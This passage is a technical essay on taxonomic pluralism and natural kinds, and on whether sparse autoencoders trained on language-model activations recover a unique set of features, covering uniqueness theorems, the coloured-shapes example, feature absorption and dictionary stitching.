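Havstad argues that defenders of the hierarchy requirement can't avoid the problem by keeping only the most basic kinds, such as the chemical elements, because isotopes can also be classified in cross-cutting ways. Carbon-14 belongs with the other isotopes of carbon, but it also belongs with the other naturally occurring radioactive isotopes, none of which is carbon. Even Brian Ellis, a leading defender of the requirement, wants to count both sulfates and copper compounds of a certain type as natural kinds, although copper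 sulfate belongs to both and neither kind contains the other.

Havstad uses an imaginary world of four objects to show that categories can cross-cut even in a very simple world. Two of the objects have one and two units, respectively, of a property $P_1$, and the other two have one and two units of a property $P_2$. The objects can be sorted by property or by amount, and nothing in this world favours either sorting.

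Lam (2019), in *Natural Kind Realism, Taxonomic Pluralism, and Relative Fundamentality*, has a better objection to treating all such classifications as equals. One of two useful classifications might be more fundamental, because belonging to its kinds explains belonging to the other's kinds. Lam develops this idea for atomic nuclei, which scientists can sort by their number of protons or by their total number of protons and neutrons. Such a ranking could settle some disputes, but it doesn't seem to help with fleas, because neither being an insect nor being a parasite explains the other.

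### Several real classifications, but not all of them

John Dupré goes further than Khalidi. His "promiscuous realism" holds that there are countless legitimate ways to sort the world into kinds, and that which one we should use depends on our purpose. One of his examples is the traditional botanical lily family, which groups onions and garlic with decorative flowers. A cook or a gardener has good reason to separate them.

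According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupré denies that this position is conventionalism, the view that people invent kinds rather than discover them, because members of a natural kind do have properties in common. Onions resemble lilies in some respects and garlic in others. Havstad makes a similar point about receptors. Scientists' interests explain why they pay attention to a grouping, but the similarities behind it exist regardless of those interests.

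So several classifications can be real even if not all of them are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something belongs to this group doesn't let you infer anything else about it. The encyclopedia makes the same point about Barsalou's "things to take from one's home during a fire", a category that is useful for planning but a poor guide to what its members are like.

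Pluralists disagree about which classifications identify natural kinds. Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, accepts Dupré's claim that no single classification is best for every purpose, but holds that only classifications made for purposes connected with knowledge can identify natural kinds. "Aquarium fish" includes lionfish and excludes cod because people like looking at lionfish. Khalidi sees nothing further to learn about aquarium fish as a group, so he doesn't count them as a natural kind. Dupré is more permissive and once defended calling whales fish in everyday contexts. He later gave up this position, but only because almost everyone had stopped calling whales fish.

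A category that depends on human customs can still satisfy the stricter rule. Marriage is a convention, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy and political views. "Dinner food" might satisfy the rule for the same reason, if knowing that people eat something at dinner helps predict its price or portion size.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969, rules out the most obvious way of measuring similarity. This complicates the simpler view that a good category groups similar things together.

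Take a flea, a housefly, a tapeworm and an earthworm. Any group either includes or excludes each animal, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible groups, counting the empty one. Suppose we measure the similarity of two animals by the number of groups that contain both. The flea and the housefly share exactly four:

- flea, housefly
- flea, housefly, tapeworm
- flea, housefly, earthworm
- flea, housefly, tapeworm, earthworm

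The flea and the tapeworm also share four groups, and so does every other pair. Once two animals are in a group, each of the other two can be in or out, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. With $n$ objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ groups. The theorem is named after the ugly duckling because, on this measure, the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The count treats two properties as one if they apply to the same objects. In *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*, Khalidi mentions the philosophers' stock example that all creatures with a heart supposedly have a kidney, and vice versa. Counting that group twice would already give it extra importance.

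To find differences in similarity, we have to give some groups more importance than others. If $w(G)$ is the weight of group $G$, the similarity of $x$ and $y$ is the total weight of the groups that contain both:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{G:\; x,y \in G} w(G)$$

When every weight is 1, every pair has a similarity of 4. If the group of insects (flea and housefly) instead has a weight of 3, the group of parasites (flea and tapeworm) has a weight of 1, and every other group has a weight of 0, then the flea's similarity is 3 to the housefly and 1 to the tapeworm. Swapping the weights of the insect and parasite groups makes the flea more similar to the tapeworm.

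The theorem shows that if all features have equal weight, every pair of things is equally similar, so we need unequal weights to tell pairs apart. Some unequal weightings make better predictions than others, so the theorem does not establish that similarity is arbitrary. Suppose we learn that the flea has six legs. A weighting that favours insects correctly predicts that the housefly has six legs too. If we learn that the flea feeds on a living host, a weighting that favours parasites correctly predicts that the tapeworm does too. A weighting that groups the flea with the earthworm wrongly predicts that the earthworm has six legs and feeds on a living host.

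That weighting would do no worse than the others if every group were equally likely to be the one that shares a new property. Of the eight groups that include the flea, four include the housefly, four the tapeworm and four the earthworm. But real properties are not spread evenly over the possible groups. The philosopher Richard Boyd argues that causal mechanisms, such as interbreeding within a species, keep certain properties together, so finding one is evidence for the rest. A good weighting follows these clusters. There is more than one set of clusters, so there can be more than one good weighting.

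### What this means for a network

Training determines how much weight a neural network gives to different distinctions. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its training favors a distinction only as far as that distinction improves predictions on the training text. Keeping track of which animals are insects helps predict the text of entomology textbooks, and keeping track of which are parasites helps with veterinary leaflets. A model trained on both kinds of text would therefore predict better by tracking both categories.

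Pluralism therefore undercuts the argument that a competent model must have found the single correct taxonomy. There is probably no such taxonomy, so a model can predict text about animals very well without finding one. Features that don't follow the Linnaean system aren't evidence that the model learned biology badly.

But pluralism does not imply that the network lacks a definite set of features. There are many good ways to arrange a library, but each library still has its books in a particular order. "Insect" and "parasite" can also appear in the same list, as the violin example showed.

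The training objective doesn't guarantee a unique list, though. It rewards correct predictions, and two networks could make the same predictions with differently organised parts. The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also affects which features end up on the list. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, it favoured nine combinations over the six features the network actually had. A category in an SAE's dictionary may therefore reflect what helped the network predict text, or what helped the SAE rebuild activations using few active features.

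Agreement between very different learners would be more informative. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve a wide range of agents, including ones whose aims and abilities differ from ours. If networks with different objectives and data came to rely on the same category, that would be some evidence that it is a natural kind in this sense. Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because they learn from text written by people, who had already sorted the world into categories.

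## Can one set of features represent several taxonomies at once?

One dictionary can represent several taxonomies at once because it can hold entries from each. The activation for a bat could be the "mammal" direction plus the "flying animal" direction, and the activation for a dolphin could be "mammal" plus "sea animal". CrossCat had to put its two groupings of animals in separate views, but a sum can include a term from each taxonomy. So we can't conclude that a network needs several dictionaries just because people sort things in several ways.

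If every object belongs to exactly one category in each taxonomy, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations perfectly, so an SAE may learn one that doesn't match the directions the network uses.

### Nine coloured shapes

The coloured shapes from the first section, a grid that Leask and colleagues also use, are simple enough to work out in full. Write $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for the network's directions for red, green and blue, and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ for its directions for circle, square and triangle. As before, they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The activation for an object of colour $i$ and shape $j$ is

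$$a_{ij} = c_i + s_j$$

and for now the SAE has no decoder bias, the constant vector that many SAEs add to every reconstruction.

The L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' values) is √2 (about 1.41) with the nine combined latents, such as "blue square", and 2 with the six separate ones. No dictionary of any size can get below √2, because each activation here has length √2. When directions of length 1 add up to an activation, their strengths must total at least the activation's length, just as a detour is never shorter than the straight line.

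A standard SAE can learn this solution exactly. The "blue square" direction has an overlap of √2 with a blue square, √2/2 with an object that shares only its colour or its shape, and 0 with any other object. If the encoder doubles this overlap, subtracts √2 and applies a ReLU, the latent is √2 on blue squares and 0 on everything else.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the same thing happens in general. With a wide enough dictionary, the L1 objective has an optimum with one latent per data point. If two latents with different directions are active on a data point, a single latent pointing straight at it gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Data points that lie in the same direction from the decoder bias can share a latent, so copies of the same blue square need only one.

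A limit on dictionary size, however, favours the separate dictionary. With three colours and three shapes, the combined dictionary has only three more entries than the separate one, but the gap grows very quickly with more taxonomies and categories. The table shows the case of five taxonomies of ten categories each, where every object has one category from each taxonomy and all directions are at right angles.

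| Latents | Dictionary size | Active per input | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five taxonomies separate | 50 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Two pairs combined, one taxonomy separate | 210 | 3 | 3.83 |
| One pair and one triple combined | 1,100 | 2 | 3.15 |
| All five combined | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

An SAE with 100,000 latents can hold all the combinations of categories, but 50 latents are too few. An SAE of intermediate size can combine some taxonomies but not others, and which ones it combines may depend mainly on which combinations are common in the training data. The researcher's choice of dictionary size therefore partly determines whether the taxonomies appear separately.

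Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a vocabulary game to explain the pressure towards separate entries. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". With a limited vocabulary, "tree" and "pavement" are the better choice. The argument relies on trees sometimes appearing without pavements, but in the grid a colour never appears without a shape.

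A combined latent isn't always an artefact. The network might represent blue squares in a special way, perhaps because they appear on road signs, and then a "blue square" entry would be correct. The activations themselves can help to tell the two cases apart. If they are sums of colours and shapes, then

$$a_{\text{blue square}} - a_{\text{blue circle}} = a_{\text{red square}} - a_{\text{red circle}}$$

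because both sides equal "square" minus "circle". A special direction for blue squares would break this equality. So the data can reveal that two taxonomies combine additively even when an SAE's dictionary contains only the combinations.

### A shift that no activation reveals

Suppose the researcher limits the dictionary to six entries and gets separate latents for colours and shapes. Their directions are still not unique. Take any vector $v$, add it to every colour direction and subtract it from every shape direction:

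$$(c_i + v) + (s_j - v) = c_i + s_j$$

Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so $v$ is added once and subtracted once, and every activation stays the same. The nine activations span only five dimensions, whereas six independent directions would span six. The missing dimension is the sum of the colours minus the sum of the shapes, $n = c_1+c_2+c_3-s_1-s_2-s_3$, which is at right angles to all nine activations. With five taxonomies, we could choose four vectors freely instead of one.

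The L1 penalty does favour one choice of $v$, but it isn't zero. Since dictionary entries have length 1, a latent's value has to equal the length of the vector it contributes, so the average cost of the shifted directions is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \lVert c_i + v\rVert + \frac{1}{3}\sum_j \lVert s_j - v\rVert$$

This is a convex function of $v$ that treats all colours alike, all shapes alike, and the two taxonomies alike. Its minimum must have the same symmetry, which leaves only vectors of the form $v = t(\bar s - \bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average colour direction and $\bar s$ the average shape direction. The squared length of each shifted direction is then $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}t + \tfrac{2}{3}t^2$, which is smallest at $t = \tfrac12$, where it equals 5/6. The total length for one colour and one shape is therefore $2\sqrt{5/6}$, or about 1.83, compared with 2 for the network's own directions.

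The latent that fires on blue objects now contributes

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\,\text{blue} - \tfrac16\,\text{red} - \tfrac16\,\text{green} + \tfrac16\,(\text{circle} + \text{square} + \text{triangle})$$

so "blue" has picked up half of the average shape and lost half of the average colour. This vector is simply the true "blue" direction with its component along $n$ removed. No activation has any component along $n$, so the latents would have to pay for that component twice, once in the colour and once in the shape, only for the two to cancel.

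Other SAEs can constrain $v$ even less. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and usually has no L1 penalty. With six entries and two active latents, every shift gives zero reconstruction error, so the loss is the same for all of them.

Unlike the combined latents, this shift leaves the categories unchanged. The shifted "blue" latent fires on all the blue objects and nothing else, so a researcher reading its examples will name it correctly, but its direction is wrong. Replacing "blue" with "red" still works, because $v$ cancels and the change is exactly red minus blue. But deleting "blue" from a blue square doesn't work as intended, because it leaves the shifted "square" direction, which contains some of every colour.

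Peng and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in hierarchies. If every input that activates "labrador" also activates "dog", one can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "labrador" direction and compensate by raising the "dog" value on labradors. They conclude that the alternatives are equivalent in terms of when each feature is active, even though their directions differ.

### How serious is the shift?

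This problem is less serious when taxonomies have many categories. With two taxonomies of $C$ categories each, the cosine similarity between the true "blue" and the shifted one that L1 favours is $\sqrt{1 - 1/(2C)}$, which is 0.91 for three categories, 0.97 for ten and more than 0.99 for a hundred.

A decoder bias also changes the best latents, because it can absorb the average colour and the average shape. The best separate latents become "blue minus the average colour" and "square minus the average shape", with a total penalty of about 1.63. The "blue" latent no longer contains any shape, but it still isn't the network's own "blue" direction, because it now has negative amounts of red and green. The penalty for the combined latents also falls, to about 1.15, so they remain the best solution under the penalty.

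In Dorrell's model, which includes a bias, a dictionary with one latent for each of a set of mutually exclusive categories and directions at right angles can't be an optimum if exactly one category is always active, but it passes a necessary test for a local optimum if sometimes none is. For features that can occur together, Dorrell gives a sufficient condition for passing the test, which applies when each feature sometimes occurs alone and sometimes none occurs. Suppose colour and shape are present independently with the same probability, and their categories are equally common. Six separate latents then meet the condition if each taxonomy is absent at least 40% of the time. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a local optimum, though, and a wide enough dictionary would still have a lower penalty if it also had entries for combinations.

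Variation in strength also helps. Suppose a vivid blue square has more colour in its activation than a pale one, so that the activation is $x c_i + y s_j$. If the shifted latents use the same two strengths, the reconstruction is off by $(x-y)v$. This error penalises the shift, but perhaps only weakly. The vector $v$ favoured by the L1 penalty has length 0.41, so when $x$ and $y$ differ by 0.1, the squared error is only about 0.0017, while the squared length of the activation is about 2. That is small compared with the error of an SAE that already leaves a few percent of the activation unexplained, and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 0.01 would be enough for the shift to lower the total loss.

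### Spark and coherence

Mathematicians studied the conditions under which sparse representations are unique well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Their simplest results assume the dictionary of directions is already known and address whether there is only one way to write a given activation as a sum of a few of those directions.

The usual exact condition involves the spark of the dictionary, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define as the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of entries. If an activation had two different representations with at most $k$ entries each, subtracting one from the other would give a dependent set of at most $2k$ entries. A representation with at most $k$ entries is therefore unique whenever

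$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

The spark of a large dictionary is very hard to compute, so researchers often use the coherence $\mu$ instead, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different entries. The representation is unique if

$$\mu\,(2k-1) < 1$$

According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), Donoho and Huo proved this result for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen extended it to every dictionary.

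The coherence condition is strict. In the 512 dimensions of the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 131,072 directions must have a coherence of at least about 0.044, so the condition covers at most 11 active entries. *The Sparsity Gap* also discusses a less restrictive result for typical cases. If the active entries are chosen at random and their strengths are generic, a second, equally sparse representation is unlikely, even when the number of active entries is nearly proportional to the number of dimensions.

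Neither condition settles which dictionary is right, as the three dictionaries for the coloured shapes demonstrate.

| Dictionary | Entries | Active per input | L1 cost (no bias) | Spark | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own directions | 6 | 2 | 2.00 | No dependent set | 0 |
| Shifted directions | 6 | 2 | 1.83 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Combined directions | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.5 |

All three dictionaries meet both conditions at the number of active entries they use, so each activation has exactly one sufficiently sparse representation in each dictionary. A good spark or coherence score therefore shows that the latents' values are well defined for a given dictionary, but another dictionary may have an equally good score.

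Allowing more active latents can make even the latents' values ambiguous. "Blue square" plus "red circle" is the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square", so an SAE with combined latents would have two equally sparse ways to represent an activation containing both objects. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a more general result, that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that is just as accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs with identical directions can therefore activate different latents on the same input.

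### When the dictionary is unknown

When researchers don't know the dictionary in advance, the data must be varied enough to determine it. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, give general conditions under which they do. Roughly, the data don't have to include every combination of features, as long as no feature always occurs with the same other feature, the directions are suitably independent, and each combination that does occur appears with enough different relative strengths.

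The grid has enough combinations, because blue occurs with circle, square and triangle, and blue is the only thing those three pairs share. But it lacks variation in strength, because every blue square combines blue and square in equal parts.

If feature strengths vary, a counting argument can prove uniqueness for the grid. Assume the dictionary has six entries and at most two are active at a time. Six entries form 15 pairs, so if blue squares occur with 16 different ratios of blue to square, at least two of those ratios must use the same pair. Blue squares with two different ratios span the plane that contains "blue" and "square", so both entries of that pair must lie in the plane.

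The same argument applies to each of the nine combinations, so each of the nine planes contains two dictionary entries, which makes 18 places to fill. An entry that points along a true colour or shape lies in three of the planes, and any other entry lies in at most one. Six entries can fill 18 places only if each fills three, so all six must be the true directions. Therefore 144 activations, 16 for each combination, are enough to determine the dictionary, which the original nine activations could not do.

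This argument depends on the limit on size. With 18 entries, each plane could have two entries to itself, and the dictionary could rebuild everything without containing "blue" or "square". Garfinkle and Hillar note that some upper bound on the dictionary's size is always necessary, since otherwise each data point can have its own entry, as the nine original activations do with the nine combined latents.

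Garfinkle and Hillar show that if the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to it. They also show that the sparse representation is unique and stable with probability one if the dictionary entries and the strengths of the active features are drawn from continuous distributions, given suitable combinations of active features and enough data.

This is a serious argument for optimism about canonical features, since it implies that a failure like the grid's would be a rare coincidence. For some properties, such as how positive a review is, feature strengths may well normally vary continuously. But the result is less reassuring for categories that are either present or absent. For example, a word is either French or not, and a network might represent this at nearly the same strength every time. Such data can be close to the exceptional case, where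 very different dictionaries can reconstruct the data with little error.

### The theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg

The classical uniqueness results compare the true dictionary with others whose size and number of active entries are limited in advance. Peng and colleagues prove uniqueness among a wider range of dictionaries. They assume that the network's activations follow the linear representation hypothesis exactly, that at most $K$ of the $M$ true features are active on any input, and that feature strengths are never negative.

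Any competing dictionary has a size $m$ and uses at most $k$ entries per input, also with nonnegative strengths. Its directions must be distinct enough that no combination of $2k$ of them comes close to cancelling out. Peng and colleagues call the competitor efficient if it satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- It has the same size and the same maximum number of active entries as the true dictionary ($m = M$ and $k = K$).
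- It needs fewer active entries ($k < K$).
- It is smaller and needs less than twice as many active entries ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

Peng and colleagues' first theorem is that if the features are rich enough, any efficient dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly is the true dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. No exact dictionary of any size could then use fewer active entries, and any exact dictionary smaller than the true one would need at least twice as many active entries on some inputs. They have also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

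The most important condition is richness. For every set of $K$ features, there must be inputs on which only those features are active, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. When $K$ is 2, every pair of features must occur together in infinitely many different ratios.

The coloured shapes violate this condition in two ways. Six features form 15 pairs, but only the nine that combine a colour with a shape occur. No object has two colours or two shapes, so "blue and red" and "square and circle" never occur. The pairs that do occur also always have the same ratio.

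The theorem's conclusion fails too. The nine combined latents rebuild every activation exactly, and they are efficient because they need one active entry where the true dictionary needs two. The shifted directions are efficient because they match the true dictionary in size and number of active entries. Both dictionaries also have directions distinct enough to meet the theorem's requirement if the threshold is 0.6, on a scale where perpendicular directions score 1. The grid doesn't contradict the theorem, since it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but it shows that some condition on the data is necessary.

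The proof helps explain why. An early step shows that the rival dictionary can represent each true direction separately. Peng and colleagues then link each true feature to the rival entries that represent it and prove that every true feature can be paired with a different entry, so the rival dictionary must have at least as many entries as there are true features. The early step fails in the grid because pure "blue" lies outside the five-dimensional space that the activations span, so no sum of combined latents can produce it.

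A taxonomy normally consists of mutually exclusive categories. Any such taxonomy violates the richness condition if each category is a separate feature and an input can have two active features.

How often this happens in a language model depends on what the features describe. Peng and colleagues work with embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. A text can mention both mammals and reptiles, or a flag that is both blue and red, so richness is more plausible for texts than for single objects or words. It is still a strong assumption, because it requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, including combinations of unrelated subjects that nobody has written about together.

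Peng and colleagues also rely on a recovery principle for the features that smaller dictionaries find. It requires features to vary in strength but doesn't require every combination of them to occur, so mutually exclusive categories can satisfy it.

### What recovery theorems for SAEs prove

A uniqueness theorem shows that the data determine the dictionary, but an SAE might still not find it. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address this problem by proving that SAEs recover the true features under certain assumptions. These proofs apply to overlapping taxonomies only if their assumptions allow an object to have a colour and a shape at the same time.

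The uniqueness result of Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, effectively doesn't cover inputs that have features from several taxonomies at once. They study a simplified SAE that has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They assume that features occur independently and that the cosine similarity between any two feature directions is zero or negative. If the features are also extremely sparse, and the SAE has as many latents as there are features, its optimal solution is unique and recovers all of them. But extreme sparsity here means that an input with any active feature almost always has only one, so an input would almost never have both a colour and a shape.

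Cui and colleagues find that SAEs generally fail to recover the features fully when the features are less sparse. In one example, two features point in opposite directions and are active at strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so the SAE's activations are 0.2 for one and zero for the other.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) allow each input to have several active features, up to a fixed number. They assume that any two features occur together rarely compared with how often each occurs, and that all feature directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. They prove that, under these conditions, the data determine the true directions up to a small error. An alternative dictionary can differ only by reordering and rescaling the features or by splitting some of them into several parts.

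A large version of the grid fits these assumptions fairly well. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 200 features, and only 1% of blue objects are square. The theorem requires this share to be far below $1/\sqrt{200}$, which is about 7%. The 10,000 combined latents would still rebuild every activation with a single active latent. The theorem assumes them away by comparing only dictionaries whose directions are nearly perpendicular, and "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. That may be a reasonable way to define the right answer, but an ordinary SAE's loss has no such restriction, and the L1 penalty is lower for the excluded dictionary.

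Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of one training method finds the features. The full method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires, while the version in the proof uses fixed biases and assumes random feature directions. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered fell sharply as the rate of co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%, which is the threshold the theory predicts. Two taxonomies with only a few categories each would have co-occurrence rates well above this threshold. In the small grid, for example, a third of the blue objects are squares.

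An SAE can go wrong even when the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single active feature. They show that when an SAE has more latents than true features, many solutions can bring this loss to zero. In an experiment with four known features, an SAE reached almost zero loss without recovering any of them.

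Their remedy is feature anchoring, which fixes some learned directions to ones the researcher already knows. In the grid, anchoring two true directions, such as "blue" and "red", would remove the shift. Anchoring "blue" restricts $v$ to the blue direction and anchoring "red" restricts it to the red direction, so $v$ must be zero.

The anchors are hard to find. The obvious method, averaging the activations of all the blue objects, gives "blue" plus the average shape. The average for red objects contains the same average shape, so subtracting the blue average from it gives only "red minus blue". To isolate "blue", a researcher would need other inputs, such as a colour with no shape, and would have to assume that the network represents "blue" the same way in those inputs.

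Nelson and colleagues make assumptions that suit exclusive categories better. They define an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs yield nearly the same directions and values, apart from order and sign, so the definition doesn't depend on knowing the true features. Their condition on combinations requires that any feature can be the only one two inputs share, and that any two features can occur in separate inputs that share nothing. It doesn't require every possible combination to occur. The grid satisfies both parts, since a blue square and a blue circle share only blue, while a blue square and a red circle contain blue and red separately and share nothing.

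They also replace a classical condition on all possible sets of entries with one that covers only the sets that arise from pairs of actual inputs. For those sets, the length of the reconstruction must stay close to the length of the vector of latent values. Researchers can measure this on a trained SAE, but checking every possible set in a large dictionary is impractical. The guarantee of near-identifiability also depends on accurate reconstruction and on data that cover the space of activations densely, and nine isolated points cover it poorly. Stability across runs is also a weaker goal than finding the network's own features, because every run could converge on the same combined latents.

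Wang and colleagues address only one of the harmless ambiguities, the order of the entries. They train their Ordered SAE to reconstruct activations from the first few entries as well as from longer portions of the list, which pushes the most common features to the front. They prove that it recovers the true features in order of frequency, but the proof relies on the classical uniqueness result, so the data must be varied enough for that result to apply.

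Their toy experiment tests SAEs on data built to have a single correct dictionary. The data use 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and continuously varying strengths. After matching each learned direction to a true one, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for ordinary SAEs and 0.81 for the Ordered SAE. The ordinary SAEs also had higher reconstruction error, so their training had failed to find the correct dictionary rather than finding another that worked equally well.

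## Do features stay the same as the dictionary grows?

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE against them as they can with simulated data. They can instead train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and compare them. If the network has a canonical feature set, a larger dictionary should keep the features a smaller one got right and add those the smaller one lacked.

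### Splitting

The standard example of feature splitting is base64. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in their smallest dictionary and three in the next size up. One of the three fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode into ordinary text.

Distinguishing letters from digits helps to predict the next token. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The digit latent therefore raises the probability of a digit much less than the letter latent does.

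This case fits the conjecture that a small dictionary summarises a larger one, but other cases fit less well. Small dictionaries often had latents for a token in any context, or for any token in a particular context. Larger ones had latents for a particular token in a particular context. One such latent responds to "the" in machine-learning text and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Because tokens and contexts cross-cut, this latent is a narrower version of both a latent for "the" in any text and a latent for any token in machine-learning text. When Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing across dictionary sizes, they found that latents could merge as well as split, which made the pattern "more complex than a tree".

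### Absorption

Feature splitting need not mislead researchers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Together they cover all tokens that start with the letter, and a researcher can see what each one does. The paper mainly examines a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a broad latent seems to track a feature but fails to fire on some cases where a narrower latent fires instead.

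"A is for Absorption" studies the first letters of tokens, where the right answer is always known. The researchers gave the language model Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a token's first letter, and trained a linear probe on its activations for each letter. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. No SAE did as well as the probes.

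One latent appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the right cases and raises few false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on the token "short", although the "starts with S" probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

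Deleting the "short" latent's contribution affected the model's answer far more than deleting any other latent's. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. So the model was relying on information about the first letter, which the dictionary represented in the "short" latent.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $f_1$ be the network's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with one latent for each feature and move a fraction $\delta$ of the first direction into the second latent:

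$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1, \qquad z_1 = 1-\delta, \qquad z_2 = 1$$

The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1$, which still equals $f_1 + f_2$, but the penalty drops from 2 to $2-\delta$. Nothing changes for other words that start with S, so the total penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" at all.

In this proof, $d_2$ can grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If all directions must have length 1, the penalty on "short" is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Absorption still reduces this penalty, but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

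Absorption brings the same saving as the "blue square" latent in the grid of coloured shapes. In that example, limiting the dictionary to six entries ruled out having one for each of the nine combinations. The same limit would not prevent absorption, which still uses only two latents for two features.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one feature could occur only together with another.

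Absorption can happen even when one category only partly contains the other. In a further simulation, the narrow feature occurred with the broad one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The broad latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Cross-cutting categories never contain one another but can overlap heavily, so they could be affected too. If most mentions of steak concern dinner, a "steak" latent could absorb part of "dinner food" as well as "meat".

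Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one, with more of it in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. First-letter latents tended to be precise but miss many cases in SAEs with few active latents, and to catch more cases with less precision in SAEs with many. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary is unlikely to solve the problem.

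### Stitching dictionaries together

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so one can add a latent from one SAE to another and check whether the reconstruction improves. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. They applied it to eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 to 98,304 entries. They also applied it to two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 entries.

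Leask and colleagues add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent reduces the smaller dictionary's error, it carries information that dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If it increases the error, the combined dictionary is counting the same information twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

The similarity of directions served as a shortcut because testing every combination would take too long. In GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to every entry of the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually helped, and more similar ones usually hurt. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

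The dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the dictionary of 768 have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary does noticeably worse on text where this latent fires. In total, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) have no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, and adding all of them to it cuts its error by almost 10%. Some of the smaller dictionary's error therefore comes from missing features, not only from blurring fine distinctions.

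Novel latents are not evidence against a canonical set, however, because a dictionary that kept all 768 entries and added 768 more would have 50% novel latents. The other 879 latents are better evidence. Each resembles at least one of the 768 entries, so there are at least 111 more of them than a one-to-one pairing would allow.

To replace reconstruction latents fairly, Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups, adding latents from the larger dictionary while removing similar ones from the smaller. The new latents mostly represented the same information with fewer active latents. Some closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

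### Taking Einstein apart

If some latents are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the dictionary of another SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four on average to rebuild each direction.

The best-known result is for a latent that fires on references to Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, give the full decomposition:

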